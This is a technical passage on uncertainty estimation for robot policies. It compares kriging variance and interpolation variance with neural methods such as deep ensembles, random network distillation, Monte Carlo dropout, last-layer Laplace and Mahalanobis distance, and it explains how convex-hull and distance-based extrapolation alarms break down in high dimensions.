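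The most direct fix is to fit a separate variogram to each part of the field. Suppose wrist angles have a standard deviation of 5 degrees on an open table and 30 degrees beside a shelf. With the same layout and length scale in both places, ordinary kriging halfway between two demonstrations gives a standard deviation of about 3 degrees on the table and 21 beside the shelf. Leung and Melkumyan (2026), in *Effective information gathering for ore estimation, evaluation and perspectives on adaptive sampling*, fitted separate covariance functions to 14 geological domains of an iron ore deposit. The achievable accuracy differed considerably between domains and was generally worse in the mineralized ones. However, an engineer who uses separate fits also needs a way to tell which domain a new input belongs to.

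Interpolation variance, which Yamamoto proposed in 2000, uses the observed values directly. It is the weighted average of the squared differences between the observed values and the kriging prediction:

S²(x₀) = Σ λᵢ (Yᵢ − Ŷ(x₀))²

where the λᵢ are the ordinary kriging weights. At the Capanema mine, it had a reasonable correlation with the size of the errors. In Kim, Shell and colleagues, in *Spatial Interpolation for Robotic Sampling*, a robot that used it to choose where to measure sound and light in an office building gathered 45% more data in a given time than one that used kriging variance. This is a gain in sampling efficiency, which does not show that interpolation variance ranks errors better.

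The three demonstrations show that interpolation variance is unsuitable for detecting extrapolation. The table gives standard deviations in degrees, assuming an exponential kernel with a length scale of 1 and a field with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

| Position of the mug | Kriging, either set of angles | Interpolation, angles 10, 12, 14 | Interpolation, angles 10, 50, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
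| 0.5 | 14 | 1.2 | 20 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.7 | 16 |

Between the demonstrations, interpolation variance distinguishes the smooth set from the erratic one. Far outside them, it stays low for the smooth set and falls for the erratic one, because it measures how much the demonstrations differ from one another, not how far away they are. Smooth kernels often produce negative kriging weights beyond the data, which can make the variance negative, so Da Rocha and Yamamoto had to adjust the weights.

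Leung and Melkumyan choose the next drill hole using a score that multiplies the kriging standard deviation by 1 + h, where h is the standard deviation of nearby grades divided by their mean. The score is high far from the data, and erratic samples nearby raise it further. Dividing by the mean makes sense for ore grades, but a robot's wrist angle can average zero, so an engineer would have to divide by something else, such as the standard deviation of all the angles.

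Another common reply is to use conditional simulation, which means generating many possible maps that agree with the samples, the variogram and the histogram, then measuring how much they differ at each place. ITRC's *Generate Geospatial Analysis Results* recommends it as a more complete description of uncertainty. But for a Gaussian field with a known mean and covariance function, the variance across many simulated maps at any one point is the kriging variance. Observed values affect this variance only if the simulation goes beyond the Gaussian model, for example by transforming the data to reproduce a skewed histogram. Simulation is more useful for questions about several points at once, such as the chance that the wrist angle will be off by more than 15 degrees anywhere along a movement.

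### Treating the variogram as known

ITRC warns that kriging uncertainties are generally too low because they leave out the error in estimating the covariance function.

Suppose the field has a standard deviation of 20 degrees and a known mean, and the demonstration at position 2 is 30 degrees above that mean. Exponential kernels with length scales of 1 and 3 fit the data equally well. For a mug at 2.5, the shorter scale predicts 18 degrees above the mean with a variance of 253 square degrees, and the longer one predicts 25 degrees above it with a variance of 113. An engineer who uses only the longer scale reports 113. Accounting for both scales gives a variance of 196, which is the average of the two variances, 183, plus 13 for the disagreement between the two predictions.

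*Bayesian kriging* extends this calculation to every plausible combination of parameters. *A comparison between Bayesian and ordinary kriging based on validation criteria* (2023) describes how the method treats the field's variance and range as random variables and carries their uncertainty into the predictions. Bayesian kriging also partly answers the criticism about observed values. In the example, the 13 square degrees arise because the demonstrated angle is 30 degrees from the mean, and would be zero if the angle equalled the mean.

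If the engineer has chosen the right type of kernel, kriging variance usually understates the uncertainty only modestly. In *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, Rivera (2026) simulated fields on a unit square with a squared-exponential kernel and fitted the same type of kernel to 36 noisy samples on a grid. At three unsampled places, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% or 92% of the time. Rivera also proves that, under suitable conditions, this kind of error shrinks as samples fill the area.

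A kernel with the wrong smoothness is a more serious problem, because the additional error does not disappear however many samples there are. The three demonstrations show how large it can be. Suppose the true kernel is exponential, but the engineer uses a squared-exponential kernel with the same length scale of 1. With a field variance of 1 and no noise, the results are:

| Position of the mug | Variance the engineer calculates | Actual expected squared error | Expected squared error with the right kernel |
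|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 2.5 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ranking is correct, but the calculated variance is too low by a factor of 29 at 0.5 and 7 at 2.5. It is about right at 5, where the demonstrations have little influence under either kernel. A wrong kernel therefore distorts the variance most near the demonstrations and just past their edge, where it is hardest to decide whether to raise an alarm. Fitting the kernel to data would reduce the mismatch somewhat because, as Rivera notes, the fit treats some of the field's roughness as measurement noise.

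Held-out errors can reveal a problem like this. Rivera divides the squared error at each held-out sample by its calculated variance, smooths these ratios across the map, and multiplies the variance at a new point by the smoothed ratio there. This brought intervals closer to the intended coverage when the assumed smoothness was wrong, but made them somewhat too wide when it was right. Bachoc (2013), in *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes*, found that cross-validation estimated the field's variance better than maximum likelihood did when the kernel was wrong.

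Such a correction applies ratios from inside the training region to predictions outside it. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the variance was accurate inside the region, so the ratios would have been close to 1 and the correction would barely have changed the fivefold and tenfold shortfalls.

### Changes that the training data cannot reveal

Data from one region cannot show that the field behaves differently in another, however the kernel is fitted. For example, every demonstration might take place on an open table, where wrist angles have a standard deviation of 20 degrees and a length scale of 20 centimetres. Beside a shelf just past the last demonstration, the length scale might be only 2 centimetres. For a mug five centimetres past that demonstration, an exponential kernel fitted to the table data gives a kriging variance of at most 39% of the sill. With the shelf's length scale, it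 would be 99%. If wrist angles also have a larger standard deviation beside the shelf, the expected squared error can exceed the fitted sill, which is the upper limit of simple kriging variance.

Wei and colleagues' models predicted across phase transitions, which seem like such a change, because the free energy itself changes smoothly. In the ferromagnet's formula, the coefficient of magnetization squared falls steadily as the temperature drops and passes through zero at the transition. Only the magnetization that minimizes the free energy behaves differently on the two sides. The data on the warm side therefore contain the trend that leads to the transition, while demonstrations on an open table include no information about a shelf. Since Wei and colleagues tested only continuous transitions, kriging variance could do considerably worse at an abrupt one.

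Geologists deal with abrupt changes by mapping them separately. *Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (2023) warns that interpolating across a geological discontinuity blurs distinct layers together, and that unbiased grade predictions depend on accurate surfaces between them. A robot engineer could likewise mark the shelf as a boundary and exclude demonstrations on the table from predictions beyond it, which would return the variance there to its maximum.

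If nobody knows about the boundary, only data from the other side can reveal it. In the shelf example, the table's kernel gives a standard deviation of at most 12.5 degrees five centimetres past the last demonstration. If the angle in one new demonstration there differed from the prediction by 50 degrees, which is at least four standard deviations, that would be strong evidence that the table's variogram no longer applies.

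## How do neural uncertainty estimates relate to kriging variance?

In the phase-transition experiment by Wei and colleagues, the variance of a Gaussian process badly understated the errors of a neural network trained on the same data. Since most robot policies are neural networks, an engineer may prefer an uncertainty estimate that also comes from neural networks. Four common ones are deep ensembles, random network distillation, Monte Carlo dropout and the last-layer Laplace approximation. None requires a variogram, but under idealised conditions all except dropout calculate the expected squared error of a linear prediction, as kriging does. This shows which covariance function each of these three assumes.

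### Four ways to get a variance from a network

A deep ensemble is a set of copies of the policy, all trained on the same demonstrations but from different random starting weights. At a new input, each copy outputs an action, and the ensemble variance is the variance among these actions. If five copies output wrist angles of 10, 12, 13, 15 and 20 degrees, the ensemble variance is 14.5 square degrees.

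Random network distillation uses two additional networks. The target network has fixed random weights, and the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs. The squared difference between their outputs is small on familiar inputs and usually larger on unfamiliar ones, so it measures novelty. The target's outputs are arbitrary, so the method needs no demonstrated actions and also works for a policy trained by reward.

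Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and takes the variance of the outputs. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, documentation for engineering software, gives 20 to 30 runs as typical. It also warns that engineers can easily forget to turn dropout back on after training, when software normally disables it. The variance is then exactly zero for every input, and no error message appears.

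*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that engineers can apply the last-layer Laplace approximation to a network that is already trained. The method leaves the network unchanged. The last layer usually multiplies a vector of features, the network's final embedding, by a set of weights. The method measures how steeply the training error rises when these weights move away from their trained values. Where the error hardly rises, the data do not determine the weights precisely, so the method gives them a large variance and calculates the resulting variance of the output.

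The methods differ a lot in cost:

| Method | Extra training | Extra work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | Four more policies | Four more network runs |
| Random network distillation | One predictor network | One run of each additional network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the policy already uses dropout | 20 to 30 network runs |
| Last-layer Laplace | None | About d² operations for d features |
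| Kriging on embeddings | None, apart from fitting the kernel | About n² operations for n training inputs |

With 512 features, the last-layer Laplace approximation takes about 260,000 operations per input, compared with 100 million for kriging with 10,000 training images. Extra network runs add more computation for designs like Diffusion Policy, which already runs its network several times for each action.

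### What a wide ensemble calculates

Ensembles are linked to kriging even before training. A network with one hidden layer outputs a sum of contributions from its hidden units. If the weights are random and independent, and there are very many units, the central limit theorem makes the outputs at any set of inputs jointly normal. An untrained, very wide network is therefore a random draw from a Gaussian process.

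The covariance function of that process depends on what each unit calculates. Marinescu (2026), in *The Connection between Kriging and Large Neural Networks*, lists several cases. Units that calculate a cosine can produce the squared-exponential kernel. The more common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, produces a kernel that depends on the lengths of the two input vectors and the angle between them. Most such kernels depend on where the inputs lie as well as how far apart they are, so a single variogram cannot describe them.

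Training changes the network in a way that is also simple when the network is very wide. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, show that each weight then moves so little that the output is practically a linear function of the changes in the weights. A single function, the neural tangent kernel, governs the result:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

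Here ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of the network's output at x with respect to each weight. The kernel measures how much a small training step at one input changes the output at another. If the kernel is large for two mug positions, correcting the wrist angle at one position also shifts the angle at the other.

Suppose training continues until the network fits the demonstrated actions Y exactly. Let f₀ be the untrained network and X the training inputs. The trained output at a new input x is

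f(x) = w′Y + [f₀(x) − w′f₀(X)]

where the weights w come from the tangent kernel in the same way that kriging weights come from a covariance function. The term w′Y is the same for every member of the ensemble. Only the part in brackets differs, because each member started from a different f₀. That part is the error from predicting the untrained network's output at x from its outputs at the training inputs, using the weights w.

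Its variance is therefore the expression V that kriging minimises, evaluated at w, with the covariance function of untrained networks:

V(w) = C₀(x, x) − 2w′k + w′Kw

Kriging with the same covariance function C₀ uses the weights that minimize V. An ensemble uses the weights that training produces, so in this limit its variance can equal the kriging variance but can't be lower.

The calculation is the same as kriging with the wrong kernel, so the earlier example suggests how large the difference could be. If C₀ were the exponential kernel and the tangent kernel were the squared exponential, the ensemble variance at position 2.5 would be 0.96 and the kriging variance 0.63.

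The two variances agree if the engineer freezes every layer except the last, since the tangent kernel then equals C₀. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) close the gap while training all the layers. They add a fixed random function to each network, chosen so that the covariance before training equals the tangent kernel. The weights w are then optimal, and the ensemble variance is exactly the kriging variance with Θ as the covariance function. They prove that this variance is at least as large as an ordinary ensemble's. The formula for V shows why, since the added function contributes its own prediction error on top of the existing one. For very wide networks, an ordinary ensemble's variance thus lies between the kriging variances using C₀ and Θ.

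### Random network distillation as an ensemble

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) extended these results to random network distillation. Before training, the predictor and the target are independent random networks, so the covariance of their difference is twice C₀. Training the predictor changes this difference in the same way that training changes an ensemble member. The expected squared error is therefore 2V(w), twice the ensemble variance.

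In practice the two networks usually have many outputs, and the signal is the average squared error across them. Zanger and colleagues prove that, in the same limit, half this average over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance of K + 1 ensemble members, so an ensemble of five is equivalent to random network distillation with four outputs. Both estimates have a standard deviation of √(2/K) times the true variance, or 71% of it for K = 4. With 512 outputs, which share all the layers except the last, this falls to 6%. Adding outputs reduces the noise with much less compute than training more policies, provided that the outputs behave independently, as they do in the limit.

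Zanger and colleagues also modify the target the way He and colleagues modified the ensemble. The error then has the distribution of a Bayesian posterior, and its variance is the kriging variance with the tangent kernel. Zanger and colleagues compared 512 networks with one distillation network that had 512 outputs, using ten training inputs and 5,000 test inputs in three dimensions. The discrepancy between the two methods shrank sharply as the networks got wider, for both the ordinary and modified versions.

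Real policies break several of the assumptions. A network in this limit keeps the same tangent kernel throughout training, so it never learns new features, but much of what a practical policy does is learn features from camera images. The theory also assumes tiny training steps that each use all the data, while engineers normally train on small random batches. In reinforcement learning, the training set changes as the policy improves. Lee and colleagues found that the theory still described the variation among networks of practical size, including one used for image recognition. Zanger and colleagues leave open how well their equivalences hold for networks that learn features.

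Pretraining can also break the assumption that ensemble members start from different random weights. If every member starts from the same pretrained weights, f₀ is the same for all of them, and the theory gives an ensemble variance of zero even for unfamiliar inputs. Any disagreement between members then has to come from the order of the training data or from newly added layers with random weights.

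### From kriging to Mahalanobis distance

An alarm that needs less computation uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of the training embeddings, scaled by their covariance. With one feature, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean. It ranks inputs exactly as a particular kind of kriging does, even though it looks like a coverage metric because it involves no field and no actions.

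Suppose the right action is a linear function of the features φ(x) from a policy's last layer:

Y(x) = m + φ(x)′b

The weights in b are independent with mean zero and variance s², so the values at x and x′ have covariance s²φ(x)′φ(x′), the linear kernel. Ordinary kriging applies because the mean, m, is unknown.

Let φ̄ be the average feature vector of the n training inputs, Σ the covariance matrix of their features, and τ² the noise variance of the demonstrations. It helps to replace m with m₀, the action at φ̄. The errors in estimating m₀ and b are then uncorrelated, because the training features are centred on φ̄. The variance of m₀ is τ²/n, and the covariance of b is (nΣ/τ² + I/s²)⁻¹. Adding their contributions at a new input gives the ordinary kriging variance:

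σ²(x) = (τ²/n) [1 + (φ − φ̄)′ (Σ + (τ²/ns²) I)⁻¹ (φ − φ̄)]

The squared Mahalanobis distance is (φ − φ̄)′Σ⁻¹(φ − φ̄). The expression inside the brackets of the formula differs from this only by the constant 1 and the small amount τ²/(ns²) added to each feature's variance. This regularisation keeps the distance finite. If every demonstration took place at one table height and a feature measured only that height, its training variance would be zero, and a change of Δ in the feature would make the ordinary Mahalanobis distance infinite. In the formula, the same change adds s²Δ² to the predictive variance, because the data have not reduced the original uncertainty about that feature's weight.

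The last-layer Laplace approximation gives the same formula for a policy trained on squared error. The approximation is exact in this case because the error is quadratic in the last-layer weights. If the layer has an intercept with a flat prior, the variance is the ordinary kriging variance above. A Mahalanobis alarm and a last-layer Laplace alarm on the same features are therefore nearly the same test.

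### A gap between two clusters

The linear kernel assumes that the right action changes linearly between any two sets of demonstrations. Suppose a policy has one feature, which equals −1 in 25 demonstrations and +1 in another 25. The noise variance is 0.25 and s² is 1. The table compares the linear kernel with a squared-exponential kernel that has a length scale of 0.2, a sill of 1 and a known mean.

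| Feature value | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Variance, linear kernel | Variance, squared-exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.012 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.025 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50 | 1.00 |

No demonstration is near 0, yet the Mahalanobis distance there is zero because 0 is the average of the training features. The linear kernel even assigns less uncertainty to 0 than to the demonstrated values. Under the squared-exponential kernel, each cluster is five length scales from 0, so its correlation with 0 is only about 0.000004 and the variance at 0 is almost equal to the sill.

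The right answer depends on the task. If the feature represents the mug's position and the wrist turns steadily as the mug moves, the policy may need no data beyond the two clusters. But if −1 means passing a post on the left and +1 means passing it on the right, a linear last layer sends the arm straight into the post when the feature is 0, which is where the Mahalanobis alarm is least likely to go off.

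The squared-exponential kernel gives a high variance at 0 only because its length scale is short. With a length scale of 2, the variance there would be 0.04. If actions differ between the clusters but hardly at all within them, an engineer has little evidence for estimating the length scale, because no pairs of points lie at intermediate distances.

Another remedy is to give each cluster its own mean. If the features within each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.05, the middle would be 20 standard deviations from either mean. This works when demonstrations fall into separate groups, but the images from a moving robot tend to trace continuous paths that don't obviously divide into clusters.

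Monte Carlo dropout can miss the gap too. In the simplest case, dropout acts only on the features entering the last layer. Each feature is switched off with probability p, and the remaining ones are scaled up to keep the average output the same. With fixed last-layer weights bⱼ, the variance of the output is

p/(1 − p) × Σ bⱼ²φⱼ²

The training inputs affect this formula only through the trained weights and features. In the two-cluster example, the variance is zero at 0. Raising the dropout rate p from 0.1 to 0.5 without changing the weights makes every variance nine times as large. NVIDIA recommends a version that learns the rate during training, but it still doesn't measure distance from the training data.

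A full ensemble is more likely to detect the gap between the clusters because its members can learn different features, so an input halfway between the clusters in one network's feature space may lie elsewhere in another's. All of these comparisons also assume that the features still distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which depends on how the network was trained.

### Far from the data

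The last rows of the table show that the variance levels off under a stationary kernel, which depends only on the separation between inputs, but grows with the square of the distance under a linear one. The linear kernel can therefore rank remote inputs by distance, as universal kriging with a straight-line trend can, but its variance may not signal extrapolation until an input is already far from the data. At a feature value of 2, twice as far from the centre as any demonstration, the linear variance is only 2.5 times its value at the demonstrations.

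ReLU networks are harder to predict. Each one is piecewise linear, so along any straight path its slope eventually becomes constant. If the slopes differ between ensemble members, the variance grows with the square of the distance. If they agree, the ensemble stays confident however far the input is from the training data.

For example, suppose the demonstrated wrist angles at positions 0, 1 and 2 are 10, 12 and 14 degrees. Five networks that all continue this trend will predict about 30 degrees at position 10. If a shelf there requires 60 degrees, all five are wrong by about 30 degrees, even though the variance of their predictions is close to zero.

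In the wide-network limit, the ensemble variance does not depend on the demonstrated angles, so a simple trend could not cause such agreement. In a real ensemble, it presumably can, because the members learn features that suit the same trend. A small ensemble can also agree by chance. Under the distribution that Zanger and colleagues derived, the measured variance at a given input has about a 2% chance of being less than a tenth of its true value with five very wide networks, and about a 10% chance with three.

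A network that learns to output its own variance has a similar problem. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, trained one on noisy data from a curve between 0 and 10. The predicted variance was too small within that interval and did not increase outside it, where there was no training data to constrain it. They addressed this by measuring the distance from each input to the nearest of a set of reference points and moving the variance towards a preset value as this distance increased. The variance then levels off as it does in a stationary Gaussian process, so the engineer again has to choose something like a sill and a range.

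### Tests under distribution shift

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including the strength of concrete and the resistance of yacht hulls. They used three kinds of test data. The familiar data came from the same conditions as the training data. The soft shift used conditions that overlapped with those in training but occurred at different frequencies. The hard shift used conditions largely or entirely missing from training, such as concrete older than any in the training set. They tuned every method on the training conditions only, as an engineer would have to before deployment.

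Their Gaussian process uses the same variance formula as simple kriging, with added noise and, for larger datasets, a sparse approximation. The table gives the average share of true values inside the intervals that should contain 95% of them.

| Method | Familiar data | Soft shift | Hard shift | Average interval width under hard shift, relative to the range of true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
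| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |

All three methods failed under the hard shift. The Gaussian process had the highest coverage, with much wider intervals. When Lawal and colleagues scored the methods on width and accuracy together, they found no systematic difference among the 11 methods that always give an interval. With only seven datasets, they could easily have missed a real difference.

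The choice of kernel had a large effect on the Gaussian process's intervals. On data from a ship's gas turbine, a squared-exponential kernel covered every true value at untested speeds, but only because its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of values. Choosing kernels by validation on the training conditions reduced coverage to 80%. On building-heating data, the same procedure raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Across the tuned methods, improvement on the training conditions had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvement under the hard shift. This is direct evidence that demonstrations inside a training box may not reveal which kernel will work outside it.

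The methods also extrapolated differently on the building data. The models learned from buildings with glazing up to 25% and then predicted the heating load at 40%, where the true average was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. In one run, the ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5, while the Gaussian process turned back towards its mean and predicted 21.9, with a wider interval. The ensemble was more accurate here because the trend happened to continue.

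The ensemble ranked errors fairly well, which is mainly what matters for an alarm. Under the hard shift, the median rank correlation between interval width and error size across the datasets was 0.65, compared with 0.22 to 0.23 for methods that predict quantiles with decision trees. The ensemble's members disagreed more where their errors were larger, but the disagreement was still too small relative to those errors.

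NVIDIA's documentation describes a measure of this shortfall called the growth ratio, which divides the growth in predicted standard deviation from familiar to unfamiliar data by the growth in typical error. A ratio of 1 means uncertainty grew by the same factor as error. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the tenfold and fivefold shortfalls in the Gaussian process's variance correspond to ratios of about 0.32 and 0.45. Multiplying every standard deviation by a constant fitted to familiar data doesn't change the ratio, because the constant cancels.

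Rescaling also requires holding out whole demonstrations, for the same reason as in the elk study. Lawal and colleagues measured the effect on jet engine data, using intervals whose width is set from held-out errors. The intervals covered 96% of the values for new engines when they held out whole engines, but 90% when they held out single measurements at random.

Neither these variances nor coverage metrics detect concept shift. In one dataset, models trained on a low-cost air sensor's readings from before December were tested on its winter readings. On any single input variable, at most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the earlier range, but the relationship between the readings and the true pollution had changed. The Gaussian process did worst of the methods that always answered, with coverage of about 71%, although its coverage was among the highest when the inputs were new.

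Lawal and colleagues also tested a method that trains a classifier to distinguish training inputs from a batch of deployment inputs, then gives no interval when there are too few comparable training examples. On the five datasets with entirely new conditions, it gave no interval for 98% of the inputs on average. That is close to what an extrapolation alarm should do, but on the small yacht dataset it also gave no interval for 31% of familiar inputs. On the concrete data, it gave intervals for only 3% of the unfamiliar inputs, and those intervals contained just 67% of the true values.

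The benchmark did not include random network distillation, the last-layer Laplace approximation or Mahalanobis distance. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Daxberger and colleagues, which found the Laplace approximation's calibration competitive with deep ensembles, with negligible overhead. It also cites a 2019 evaluation by Ovadia and colleagues in which ensembles consistently did best under shift. That seems to conflict with the newer benchmark, where dropout had higher coverage. But the 2019 evaluation used classification tasks with artificially corrupted inputs, so its results may not carry over to predicting continuous quantities such as wrist angles.

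The ranking of methods by variance can change from one dataset to another. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with BatchEnsemble, which uses fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights. Under distribution shift, epistemic uncertainty was highest for the deep ensemble on census data, for BatchEnsemble on breast cancer data, and for dropout on speech sounds. On the census data, BatchEnsemble gave much lower epistemic uncertainty than the other two but scored best on every measure of uncertainty quality. A larger variance is therefore not necessarily a better warning, and an engineer who switches methods or tasks has to set the alarm threshold again.

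## What breaks when the inputs have many dimensions?

A mug's position along a line is a single number, whereas a camera image is hundreds of thousands of numbers, and even an embedding usually has hundreds. The formulas for coverage and kriging variance still work with that many dimensions, but an alarm based on them can go off for every input or for none.

### Nearly every input is outside the hull

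An input passes the convex hull test for interpolation if it is a weighted average of training inputs. Balestriero and colleagues argue that new inputs almost never pass in more than about 100 dimensions. They draw on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for random points in a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the probability that a new point lies inside the convex hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if it is below. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

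*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, so almost every new point is more extreme than the training points in some direction. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that for other distributions, too, the number of points needed to enclose new ones grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

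Embeddings have the same problem. Balestriero and colleagues took embeddings of 512 numbers from an image-recognition network and kept only a few randomly chosen numbers from each. With a million training images, 90% of new images lay inside the hull when they kept 10 numbers, 26% when they kept 20, and 1% when they kept 30. Keeping more numbers can't raise this share, because a point outside the hull on 30 of the numbers is also outside it on all 512.

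A hull alarm on a camera-based policy would therefore go off for nearly every image, including those from successful rollouts. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes relaxing the test by enlarging the hull by a margin. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a measure of distance, because a prediction just outside the hull may still be trustworthy.

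The main objection to the hull result is that real data do not fill the space. If only a mug's position and orientation on a table vary, three numbers determine the whole image, so the images lie near a three-dimensional surface. Balestriero and colleagues reply that the result depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the surface, not on the dimension of the surface itself. For example, if an embedding represents the angle of a mug's handle as a point on a circle, the data have only one dimension, yet every new angle lies outside the hull of the training angles, however many there are, because a straight line between two points on a circle cuts through the inside.

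Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, answers that one should measure the hull along the curve, which in the circle example means using the angle as the coordinate. Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, then trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer to between 2 and 16 and reconstruct the original 128. Reconstructions from eight numbers, or even four, preserved the original accuracy. In these compressed coordinates, almost all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

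Compression can also make points look like interpolation when they aren't. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to draw the corners of 8- and 12-dimensional cubes in two dimensions. Every corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the others, but all eight methods made many corners look surrounded. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression passed a stricter test, since the network still classified images correctly from the reconstructions. The test images were ordinary, though, so this doesn't show that the compressed coordinates would keep whatever distinguishes an unfamiliar image.

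*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right, because they describe different spaces. For an alarm, it matters more whether hull membership predicts errors. Bonnasse-Gahot tested this on images compressed to 16 numbers each, with about half of the test images inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image was the main predictor of correct classification, while hull membership was unreliable. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, and images just outside it were usually classified correctly.

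### When the nearest example is hardly nearer than the rest

That result favours coverage metrics based on distance, but they too degrade as dimensions are added. A grid with spacing 0.1 needs about 10^d points to cover a d-dimensional cube with sides of 1. That is 100 points for a mug's position on a table, ten million for the seven joint angles of a typical robot arm, and 10^100 for 100 inputs. Even with 10^100 points, the centre of each grid cell would be 0.5 from the nearest point, which is half the width of the cube.

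Distances also become more alike. For two random points in the cube, each coordinate adds 1/6 to the squared distance on average, so the typical squared distance is d/6, as *SunBURST* (2026) notes. The distance is about √(d/6), and its standard deviation stays near 0.24 however large d is. Consequently, as *Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) states, the gap between the nearest and farthest distances tends to a constant as d grows, while their ratio approaches one.

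With 10,000 random training points in a unit square, the nearest is typically about 0.005 from a new input and the farthest is more than a hundred times as far away. In 100 dimensions, the nearest is about 3.2 away and the farthest is about 4.9 away. In 10,000 dimensions, the distances are about 40 and 42.

This makes a count of nearby examples very sensitive to the chosen radius. In the 100-dimensional case, a radius of 3.5 includes about 50 of the 10,000 training points and a radius of 3.8 includes about 1,100. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that a small amount of noise is also likely to change which example is nearest, and that a few points, called hubs, become the nearest neighbour of many others without being meaningfully close to them.

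The most serious effect for an alarm is that a large change in one input barely changes the distance to the training data. Suppose one of the 100 inputs is table height, which ran from 0 to 1 in training, and a new table has a height of 1.5. This adds about 0.9 to a squared distance of about 10.4, so the distance to the nearest example rises from 3.2 to 3.4. That distance varies by almost as much among ordinary cases, so the dissimilarity index would not reliably flag the table.

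The environmental similarity surface, which checks one variable at a time, would flag it. But with many variables and few demonstrations, this method also flags most ordinary inputs. With 50 demonstrations, a new value from the same distribution has a 2 in 51 chance of falling outside the training range. With 100 independent variables, 98% of ordinary inputs would fall outside the range on at least one variable. With 10,000 independent training inputs, that share drops to 2%, and the check becomes a useful supplement to distance.

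These figures assume that the inputs vary independently, which embeddings rarely do. According to *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (2024), earlier researchers observed that distances are less concentrated when variables are strongly correlated, and concluded that the data's intrinsic dimension matters more than the number of inputs. For features that are roughly normal, an engineer can estimate an effective dimension from the variances v₁, v₂, … along the principal directions of the data:

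effective dimension = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

If five directions share 90% of the variance of a 512-number embedding equally, and the other 507 share the rest equally, distances vary about as much, relative to their average, as they would with six independent features. Distance can still be informative there, but novelty confined to the 507 low-variance directions would be hard to detect.

### A short length scale makes everything look new

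Kriging turns distances into correlations, so the way it fails depends on the length scale ℓ. With a squared-exponential kernel, two random points in the cube have a typical correlation of

exp(−(d/6) / 2ℓ²)

With ℓ = 0.5, this is exp(−d/3). The last column of the table uses a length scale that grows with the number of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Typical squared distance | Typical correlation, ℓ = 0.5 | Typical correlation, ℓ = 0.5√d |
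|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.001 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 3 in 10¹⁵ | 0.72 |

In two dimensions, a single random demonstration is fairly informative about any other point in the square. In 100 dimensions, even the nearest of 10,000 training points, at a distance of 3.2, has a correlation of only about one in a billion with the new input. It removes about 10⁻¹⁸ of the variance, which is too little for double-precision arithmetic to register, so the computed extrapolation score is exactly 1 for both a held-out demonstration and an image of a different room.

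The problem starts well below 100 dimensions. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) compares how much a Gaussian process with this length scale can learn from evenly spread points with how much a model that treats all points as independent can learn. With 18 inputs, the two became visibly different only after about 3,000 points, and with 24 inputs they were still not visibly different at 5,000.

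It is easy to notice when the kriging variance flags every input as extrapolation. Those flags may be correct under the model. If the right action really changed completely over a distance of 0.5 in each of 100 independent directions, no feasible set of demonstrations would reveal it. But if the policy still works on held-out inputs, that is evidence that the length scale is too short.

### A long length scale makes everything look alike

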